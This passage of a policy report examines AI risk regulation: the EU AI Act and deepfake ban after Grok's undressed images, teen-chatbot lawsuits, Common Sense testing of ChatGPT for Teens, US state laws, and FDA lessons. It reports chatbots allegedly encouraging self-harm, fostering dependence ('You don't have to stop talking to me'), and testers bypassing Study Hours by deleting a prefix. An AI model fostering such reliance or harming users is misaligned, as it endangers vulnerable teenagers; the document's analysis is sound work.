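| AI Act: general-purpose models | Document the model; for the most powerful, also test it and assess its risks | Keep assessing those risks and report serious incidents | In force since 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
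| AI Act: high-risk systems | Manage risks and test against set limits | Monitor throughout the system's life | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts |
| AI Act: sexual deepfakes | Do not market a system that makes them | Do not use one | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Analyse the product's risks | Investigate complaints, report accidents, recall dangerous products | In force since 13 December 2024 |
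| Product Liability Directive | No separate duty | Compensate people whom a defective product injures | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to the model's maker. A model counts as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, or if the Commission designates it. Its maker must then evaluate it, including by red teaming, and reduce the risks it finds. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Signatories decide in advance which risks they will accept, test the model before release, send a report to the Commission's AI Office, and keep monitoring the model afterwards.

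Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code mentions child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images only among further examples that a company may consider. xAI signed the safety chapter, but it could have followed the chapter closely without testing for what Grok did in December. An image model may also fall below the computing threshold.

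EU lawmakers responded to that gap with a ban. They added it to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that also postponed the high-risk duties (Faisal, 2026: *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). The ban covers realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, as well as child sexual abuse material (text quoted in Jarovsky, 2026: *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

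The ban affects general image tools as well as apps built to undress people. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers may market an AI system in the EU only if it has adequate technical safeguards against producing such material. A company therefore has to consider this misuse before release, whatever the size of its model. The AI Act's duty to mark AI-made images in a machine-readable way, which has applied to older systems since the same day, helps victims much less, because people may still share a picture that a mark can show is fake.

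The General Product Safety Regulation is broader but fits Grok poorly. It requires manufacturers to analyse a product's risks before sale and to keep a register of complaints afterwards. But it was written mainly for physical goods, and how far it covers a software-only service is unsettled. It aims to protect the health and safety of consumers, so it doesn't obviously protect someone who appears in a stranger's picture.

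The new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. The claimant doesn't need to have bought or used the product.

A woman whom Grok had undressed in an image would still find it hard to claim compensation. The directive covers medically recognised psychological injury, but a violation of privacy alone isn't enough. If she could prove such an injury and a defect, X's argument about its users would be of limited help, because a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to her. The pictures from the turn of 2026 predate the new rules, which will apply only to products marketed or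 substantially modified after 9 December 2026.

The directive is also relevant to the claim that developers can't foresee everything. In most cases, a manufacturer can avoid liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. This depends on what anyone could have known, so a company can't use the defence just because it didn't look for the defect. A thorough risk assessment gives the company evidence for this defence, but could also hurt its case if it describes a danger that the company then ignored.

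### Objections, and whether the duties work

Companies have objected mainly to the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI accepted the safety chapter but called other parts harmful to innovation. That month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Their request was reasonable for the high-risk rules, because the technical standards meant to explain those rules were late, which made it hard for firms to prepare.

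The Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed the postponement in November 2025. The consumer federation BEUC criticised the package as deregulation that would benefit almost nobody except large technology companies. The delay gives many developers another year before they must assess high-risk systems under the Act. But it doesn't explain what happened with Grok, since the Digital Services Act already applied to X and recognising this danger didn't require a technical standard.

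Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new provisions as much as it needs to enforce the old ones, which the US government is pressing it to enforce less. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) lends her some support, reporting that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU when the ban came into force. It is too early to call the ban a failure, but it will be harder to enforce against small and anonymous sites than against X.

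Meta's record suggests that the duty to assess risks doesn't change much by itself. On 3 December 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from fraudulent advertisements, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures. Meta can still contest the finding. It had identified the risk in its first four annual reports, but the risk remained largely unchanged throughout, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). X had left the relevant risk out of its reports, but Meta's yearly reporting did not prevent harm either.

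These cases became public because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often platforms have quietly changed or dropped a function because of an assessment. There is better evidence that a regulator's attention can change what a platform does. While investigating X, Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. The fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it immediately after Ofcom raised it.

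## Chatbots and young users in the United States

When a lonely teenager comes to depend on a chatbot, the harm builds up over weeks or months of private conversation, whereas Grok's pictures did visible damage within days. Each reply may look harmless by itself. The teenager may value the chatbot's company too much to complain about it, and parents often can't see the conversations. Many young people could be affected. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) cites a survey in which two thirds of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot.

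### The lawsuits

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship, according to KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. She also alleged that the company had offered the product to children without adequate safeguards or warnings. Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground and let most of the claims go ahead.

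Other families accused Character.AI of giving their children sexual content or encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's. A settlement doesn't include a court finding, so these cases won't establish whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death or what testing the company should have done.

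Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). On 2 December it named a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, as the winning bidder for its platform and AI models, at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the new owner is committed to upholding its safety standards. The deal also covers 21 million user accounts and still faces a court hearing in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Forty-two state attorneys general had tried to block the sale of the company's data. They say 2.1 million of the accounts belong to minors, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot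 Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

The bankruptcy shows a weakness in relying on lawsuits to make companies careful. A family that wins compensation from a bankrupt company has to share the remaining assets with other creditors, and the product can stay on the market under an owner who had no part in the original decisions.

The best-known case against OpenAI began in August 2025, when Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o to one week so that it could launch the model before a Google event. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but no one intervened. If the second allegation is true, OpenAI failed to act on a danger its monitoring had detected, much as xAI knew about Grok's pictures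 for 11 days before restricting them.

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown signs of risk before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. The last argument is the weakest as a matter of safety, because a company can foresee that a distressed 16-year-old won't follow the terms of use. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI had acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. Tests of single replies would miss this fault, though the admission doesn't establish what caused Adam's death.

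Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

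### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of serious distress when they use ChatGPT. It first wrote detailed descriptions of the signs and of good and bad answers, and had outside clinicians check them. It then searched real conversations for the signs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these results:

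| Sign | Weekly users | Messages | Claimed fall in unsatisfactory answers in real use | Fall found by clinicians on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* notes that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users was about 1.2 million people. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The figures cover users of all ages and give no separate estimate for teenagers.

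OpenAI warns that small changes in method can change such figures considerably. Suppose 1,000 in every million users really show a sign, and the detection system finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, it will flag about 1,400 people in total, or 0.14%. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will flag about 1,900, or 0.19%. The estimate would rise by more than a third although nobody's condition had changed. A system that misses more cases could make the estimate too low instead.

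At this scale, even a small failure rate would affect many people. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people in a week. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people have suicidal thoughts or psychotic symptoms without using a chatbot.

The claimed improvements are harder to judge. OpenAI measured the fall in failures in real use by comparing the model it introduced on 3 October with the 15 August version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, on conversations that OpenAI had chosen because they were difficult. Both comparisons favour the new model, but OpenAI didn't publish the failure rates in real use, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT still answered badly. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether an answer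 was acceptable. None of these figures show whether fewer people came to harm, because they describe only ChatGPT's answers.

### Safeguards added after the first lawsuits

The companies introduced most of their specific protections for young or distressed users after families had gone to court:

- **After the Garcia suit:** Character.AI added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources, among other changes.
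- **September 2025:** OpenAI announced that it was beginning to send conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before answering, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported. Later that month it introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents in some high-risk situations.
- **3 October 2025:** OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress.
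- **27 October 2025:** OpenAI said it would make its new evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies standard for future models.
- **29 October 2025:** Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. They could still create one-off stories and videos.
- **January 2026:** OpenAI said it would use a model to estimate users' ages and would automatically give those it judged to be under 18 a more protected version.
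- **18 August 2026:** OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens.
- **10 September 2026:** OpenAI's alerts to parents about eating disorders, announced with ChatGPT for Teens, began to work.

OpenAI introduced parental controls almost three years after it released ChatGPT. It could have predicted before release that some teenagers would talk to the chatbot about suicide, and that their parents might want to know. It may have needed real use to learn how its safeguards behaved in very long conversations, although testers could have tried such conversations before release too.

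Advocates for children doubted that the new measures were enough. When OpenAI announced plans for a teenage version, Fairplay (2025), a group that campaigns against harmful marketing to children, said that ChatGPT should not be aimed at minors "until it is proven safe for them." After the launch in 2026, the experts interviewed for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* agreed that the product needed extensive independent testing before anyone could recommend it.

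Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, had been doing such testing for some time. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), published six months before Character.AI announced its block, concluded that nobody under 18 should use Character.AI or similar products. In October 2025 the nonprofit rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers even with the new parental controls (Common Sense Media, 2025). A month later it found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but still often failed to recognise other mental health conditions (Common Sense Media, press release, 20 November 2025).

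### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and settings that OpenAI turns on for accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. It is not a separate model. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts before the launch, from 13 July to 17 August 2026, and ran the same prompts again afterwards, from 25 August to 28 September, to see what the new version had changed. It used more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after.

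On 7 October the institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported failures in five key areas. The institute's own summary covers parental alerts, crisis support, friend-like conversation, study tools and age detection.

OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors but had no say in the rating. OpenAI also helps fund Common Sense Media, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Such funding might tempt a tester to be lenient, so a harsh rating is easier to trust.

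#### Alerts to parents

Testers created more than a dozen new accounts for invented teenagers and linked each to a parent's account. Posing as the teenagers, they spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. None of the linked parent accounts received an alert. The institute also ran hundreds of prompts on two other accounts over several weeks, which produced four alerts in total. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. The two that came after the launch each arrived within an hour.

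According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. OpenAI told the institute that linking takes about three hours and added this to its help page. The institute then checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer.

OpenAI's explanation therefore accounts for only some of the missing alerts. The institute goes further than its evidence when it suggests that alerts depend on a long history of troubling conversations. The accounts that produced alerts had such a history, but they had also been linked for weeks, and at least some were paid, while all the new ones were free. Any of these differences might matter. Two of the four invented teenagers had eating disorders, but OpenAI didn't turn on eating-disorder alerts until 10 September, so no earlier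 conversation could have set one off.

Whatever the cause, a parent who links an account during a crisis would reasonably expect the link to work immediately. A company could have found that problem before release by testing a few accounts for an afternoon.

#### Support in a crisis

This part of the test is stronger because the testers decided in advance what would count as a failure. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists read 390 prompts about mental health and judged that 201 called for a crisis resource. The institute then compared ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

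| The answer… | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| refers the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| gives any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| suggests talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| uses urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT for Teens gave a resource in 74% of the cases that called for one, far below the institute's threshold of 95%. ChatGPT was already below the threshold before the launch, at 77%. The difference is about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The number of answers that named a hotline fell by more, about 20 prompts, and most of that decline came from a few subjects. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on drugs and alcohol.

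The institute can't be sure that the teenage version caused these changes, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September. It also didn't measure how far its scorers agreed with one another. OpenAI objected that its own, larger dataset shows an increase in hotline information shown to users under 18 during the same period. Both results could be correct, because the number of hotline messages can rise when more teenagers discuss their troubles, even if ChatGPT names a hotline in a smaller share of the answers that need one. OpenAI could resolve the disagreement by publishing that share.

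The clinicians thought that much of what ChatGPT told distressed teenagers was sound, and that some of it was better than before the launch. It generally refused to help with self-harm or extreme dieting, and it often told users to speak to a parent or doctor. Its answers were about half as long as before, which should help someone in distress, but they used harder words. On the same prompts, from an account whose user was supposedly 13, the average reading level rose from about eighth to nearly tenth grade.

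ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. The share of its answers to the 201 serious prompts that contained a question fell from nearly all to 13%. Before the launch, it often asked questions to check whether the user was in immediate danger. Asking fewer questions may make a chatbot less likely to keep a teenager talking, which is a reasonable aim, but a chatbot that never asks whether someone is safe is less likely to recognise an emergency. The institute found that ChatGPT still often ended its answers with an offer to continue the conversation.

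#### Requests for ratings during a crisis

A tester posed as a teenager who hadn't slept for four days and was hearing voices. ChatGPT interrupted the conversation to show two answers and ask, "Which response do you prefer?" About an hour into a conversation on disordered eating, it asked a tester posing as another teenager to rate the app.

These requests come at a bad time for the user, and the user's replies would be poor evidence for OpenAI, since someone losing touch with reality may well prefer the chatbot's answer that confirms a delusion. OpenAI also trains its models on teenagers' conversations unless the teenager or a parent opts out.

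#### Friendship, homework and age

OpenAI's rules for users under 18 say that ChatGPT should not suggest it has personal feelings for them. The institute ran 168 prompts about friendship and growing up on two accounts and got mostly the same answers before and after the launch. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much time the tester spent with ChatGPT, the reply in both periods included "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested a trusted adult when another person posed a risk, but rarely did so when the risk was the user's attachment to ChatGPT. But it refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play.

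This part of the test is closest to the slow harm alleged in the lawsuits, and the hardest to interpret. A friendly sentence may comfort one teenager and make another more dependent on the chatbot. The institute could count such sentences, but it would have to follow real teenagers for months to learn how the sentences affect them.

The study tools involve less serious harm. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is meant to guide a student through homework instead of doing it. Testers got around this by deleting a short prefix from their message, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. OpenAI told Fried that it allowed this flexibility deliberately, after consulting teenagers and education experts. This choice is defensible if parents know about it. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media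 says that parents who take the announcement at face value will expect more than the product delivers.

The institute also registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and used them as young teenagers would. Over seven days and about 1,000 prompts, testers mentioned middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched an account to the teenage version. OpenAI said its system can take up to two weeks to decide and adds some weaker protections in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that the system never works, but it shows that a child who gives a false age can use the adult version for at least a week after revealing their real age.

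The institute asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests confirm that the new features work. It also asked for access to products before their release. It could measure the effect of this launch only because it happened to have tested ChatGPT in July. By the time it published its results, teenagers had been using the new version for seven weeks.

### What American law requires

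No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026). Companies have made voluntary commitments, but the group warns that they can quietly abandon them. Several states have passed laws of their own, which differ in how much they ask a company to find out:

- **New York's law on AI companions**, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a person.
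- **California's SB 243**, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to publish a similar procedure, and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. From July 2027 operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue.
- **California's SB 53**, also in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It is aimed at disasters, such as one that kills more than 50 people, so it offers little to a single teenager in distress.

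SB 243 comes closest to requiring post-release monitoring of the harm in these cases, but the referral count it requires is a poor measure of safety. In the institute's test, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in 27 of 30 answers about ADHD, where the clinicians thought none was needed, and gave none in a quarter of the cases that did need one. A count would include the unnecessary referrals but not show how many were missing. Someone would have to read a sample of conversations and judge which ones needed a referral.

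Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to go further and impose a duty of care, requiring companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would have to evaluate their products for this harm and publish the results, and families could sue if a company had been careless. The group argues that under such a law OpenAI could probably have caught the missing referrals before launching ChatGPT for Teens.

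OpenAI could have run the test, since a nonprofit did so in a few weeks. It is less certain that OpenAI would have held back the product. It might have decided that telling a teenager to talk to a trusted adult was enough, and the share of answers that gave that advice had risen to 94%. A duty to assess risks works better if someone other than the company sets the pass mark, or can at least challenge it.

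The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, has written a model law for legislators to adopt, *The People-First Chatbot Bill*. The federation says the bill addresses the harm from chatbots that companies have released "with little oversight or transparency." It stresses that the bill would not outlaw chatbots and describes it as a workable framework to encourage safer ones. The Norwegian Consumer Council took a similar position in 2023.

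Technology companies are also helping to write state chatbot laws. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, a report for NPR, found that they were trying to exempt some of their key products. Google has a direct interest, since it makes the chatbot Gemini and Garcia had sued it along with Character.AI. Legislators should consult companies that know how chatbots work, but an exemption can matter more than any of a law's requirements. If a law covers only chatbots sold as companions, for example, a company can argue that it doesn't apply to a general assistant, even one that a teenager regularly confides in.

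### The risk of cutting off useful help

Strict rules could also deprive young people of a useful tool. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom supported the bill's aim but feared that its broad restrictions might unintentionally amount to a total ban for minors.

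The worry was reasonable, because no finite number of tests can prove that a chatbot is incapable of giving a harmful answer, as the rule of three shows. A legislator could avoid this problem by setting a maximum failure rate for a defined set of cases, as the institute did with its 95% threshold.

Some evidence suggests that teenagers would lose something. The institute found ChatGPT's advice on friendships, family conflict, puberty and coming out generally suitable for their age, and some teenagers may have nobody else they feel able to ask. Alerts to parents could also harm teenagers. One of the institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and said she was afraid of what he would do if ChatGPT contacted him. An alert might save one child's life but endanger another, so a law requiring one after every disclosure would need an alternative for children who aren't safe at home.

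Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that teenagers might also move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. That is a reason for rules that cover every company, but it also counts against the institute's recommendation to remove teenagers from ChatGPT alone.

These arguments are stronger against a ban than against testing. Nobody loses useful help if a company checks before launch that its alerts arrive, that its answers suit a 13-year-old's reading level and that it doesn't ask for a rating in the middle of a crisis. Whether a ban would do more good than harm depends on what teenagers would do without the chatbot. Researchers could learn something about this by finding out where Character.AI's underage users went after the company decided to end open-ended conversations for minors, and how they have fared since.

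## What drug and medical device regulation shows

In the United States, a company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged the evidence for it sufficient. Some researchers and campaigners want the same kind of rule, known as approval regulation, for generative AI. Medicines are a useful comparison because regulators also monitor them after release, and researchers have had decades to study what each practice catches and misses.

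### From trials to withdrawal

A drug company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then runs small trials on people to look for a safe dose, larger ones to test whether the drug seems to work, and the largest, often with a few thousand patients, to compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. FDA staff examine the data and decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use.

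After a drug is approved, the manufacturer must send the FDA the reports of side effects it receives, and doctors and patients may send in their own. The FDA can require further studies or new warnings, and the most serious warnings appear in a black box on the label. If the risks turn out to be too great, the drug comes off the market, usually because the company withdraws it.

Review before sale had its best-known success when it kept thalidomide off the American market. The drug, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children worldwide. An American company applied to the FDA in 1960 to sell it. Under the law of the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept objecting that the evidence of safety was inadequate. She noticed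 reports of nerve damage in adults and asked whether the drug could harm a fetus. In November 1961 a German doctor linked the drug to the birth defects, and the American company dropped its application a few months later.

Kelsey's review protected Americans because the company had to prove its case. Her doubts were therefore enough to delay the sale until decisive evidence of the birth defects arrived from countries where people were already taking the drug. The protection was incomplete because a loosely controlled trial can do much the same harm as a release. The company had meanwhile given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients, and some children were born with defects as a result.

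Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, passed the FDA's review in 1999. In a trial published the next year, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, which the trial couldn't rule out because it had no placebo group. A later placebo-controlled trial, testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, showed about 15 heart attacks, strokes and similar events a year for every 1,000 people on Vioxx, compared with 8 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it.

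Side-effect reports could hardly have settled the question. Shortened limbs are so rare in babies that a few cases make a doctor suspicious, but a heart attack in an older person with arthritis is not unusual enough to do that. A chatbot that made some depressed users worse would be similarly hard to detect, because many depressed people get worse anyway.

Suppose a chatbot raised the yearly rate of some serious outcome from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 users. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would have to follow two groups of nearly 80,000 people each for a year and compare them. Few drug trials are that large. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many people, but only if enough users agreed to let researchers track what happened to them.

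### What later safety actions prove

Downing and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) were later withdrawn for safety reasons, received a new boxed warning or prompted an FDA safety communication. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* also cites an older estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of getting a boxed warning or leaving the market within 25 years.

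The 32% figure shows that trials before approval leave many risks undiscovered, and that someone has to keep looking for years. It is not the failure rate of the FDA's review. Only three of the drugs left the market. The rest stayed on sale with better information, and the FDA might well have approved many of them even if it had known about the risk.

A study of approved drugs can't show how much harm the review prevented, because its sample includes only drugs that passed. To measure that, researchers would need to know what the rejected drugs would have done to patients, and which drugs companies never submitted because they expected a refusal. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, but many of them don't work, and companies might have dropped some of those even without a regulator.

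Faster approval seems to leave more safety problems for monitoring to find. Of 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on limited evidence, between 2011 and 2020, 36 (69%) later had a safety action, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 32%, because most of the actions were additions to the ordinary warnings, which Downing and colleagues didn't count. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had one of the more serious kinds of action. Other studies have linked faster approval with more safety problems later. Shorter trials probably miss more problems, but the fast routes are also meant for serious illnesses, for which doctors accept more toxic drugs.

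### How many side effects go unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of side effects reported with the number researchers found or expected based on closer monitoring. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported. About half of the studies therefore found an even larger share unreported, although *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes 94% as the upper end.

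Doctors don't reliably report even life-threatening reactions. The same review cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of a disease that makes the skin peel away. Only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. At an Australian hospital, by contrast, reports were filed for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Because reporting rates vary so much, a regulator can't work out the true number of reactions by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed amount. If 1,000 people react to a drug and doctors report 6% of the cases, the regulator gets 60 reports. If a newspaper article then prompts doctors to report 12%, the regulator gets 120, even though the drug is no more dangerous.

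Regulators still depend on these reports because they can reveal rare and unexpected reactions that trials miss, as *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* points out. A few good reports can justify an investigation.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Most medical devices that contain AI reach the American market with much less evidence than a new drug. Under a process called 510(k), the maker usually has to show only that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, without running a new trial on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three of the cleared devices were tested for their effect on patients' health.

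*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for 182 recalls in total. About 43% of these recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

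Although 96.6% of the devices had no recall in their first year, 43% of the recalls happened in that period, which suggests that a company should monitor a new product most closely at the start. Lee and colleagues propose that clearances expire unless the maker supplies confirming data, which would give the maker a reason to keep studying the device.

The link between recalls and missing validation looks weaker in a later study. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. But companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of stand-alone software, so differences between types of device could explain part of the gap. After adjusting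 for this and other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that a common type of radiology device with no reported problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. The uncertainty ranges for these estimates overlap almost completely.

Missing validation is therefore a warning sign, but neither study shows that more testing would have prevented the recalls. A company that skips clinical studies may be careless in other ways. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a company may never recall a faulty device if nobody checks it.

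### Lessons for reporting AI incidents

Ren and colleagues also searched an American database of device problems and the safety notices published by 18 European countries. They found no entry in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, although matching by name may have missed some entries. A lack of reports is therefore poor evidence that a product is safe.

AI incident reporting is harder than drug reporting because a patient often has a doctor who knows what was prescribed and can recognise a reaction, while a chatbot user may have no one to do this. If trained doctors usually fail to report reactions, ordinary users will probably miss even more. The duty to report should therefore fall mainly on the company, which has the conversations and can search them.

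Reports are also easier to use if they follow a common format. Ren and colleagues could combine the American and European records because both fit an international list of 27 kinds of device problem. Each public AI incident database, however, uses its own criteria. A useful AI report would also need the date, the product version and, with the user's permission, the relevant part of the conversation. Without these details, nobody may be able to reproduce the fault after the next update. Companies would also have to publish how many people use each product, because 50 reports among 10,000 users suggest a more common problem than 50 among 100 million.

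### Proposals to require approval for AI

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, bases its proposals for AI on the FDA's regulation of novel, high-risk medical devices. It recommends that the makers of the most capable general-purpose models have to prove to a regulator, at several stages, that the risks are acceptable. The regulator and independent evaluators would get access to the model and the evidence. Oversight would continue after release and extend to the companies that build products on the model.

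In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, is more cautious about copying the FDA. It attributes much of the agency's power to its control over what reaches the market. Companies produce evidence because they can't sell a drug without it, and the agency has less leverage once a product is on sale. AI Now also points out that the FDA asks both whether a drug is safe and whether it works, and that debates about AI safety often leave out the second question.

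In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell explain why FDA-style approval is hard to apply to AI. A regulator would struggle to define the product it was approving. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, which may also spread beyond the user, and many different firms share the work of building and deploying a system. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple version of approval would suit the most advanced AI poorly, but that better testing and experience with other rules could remove some of the obstacles.

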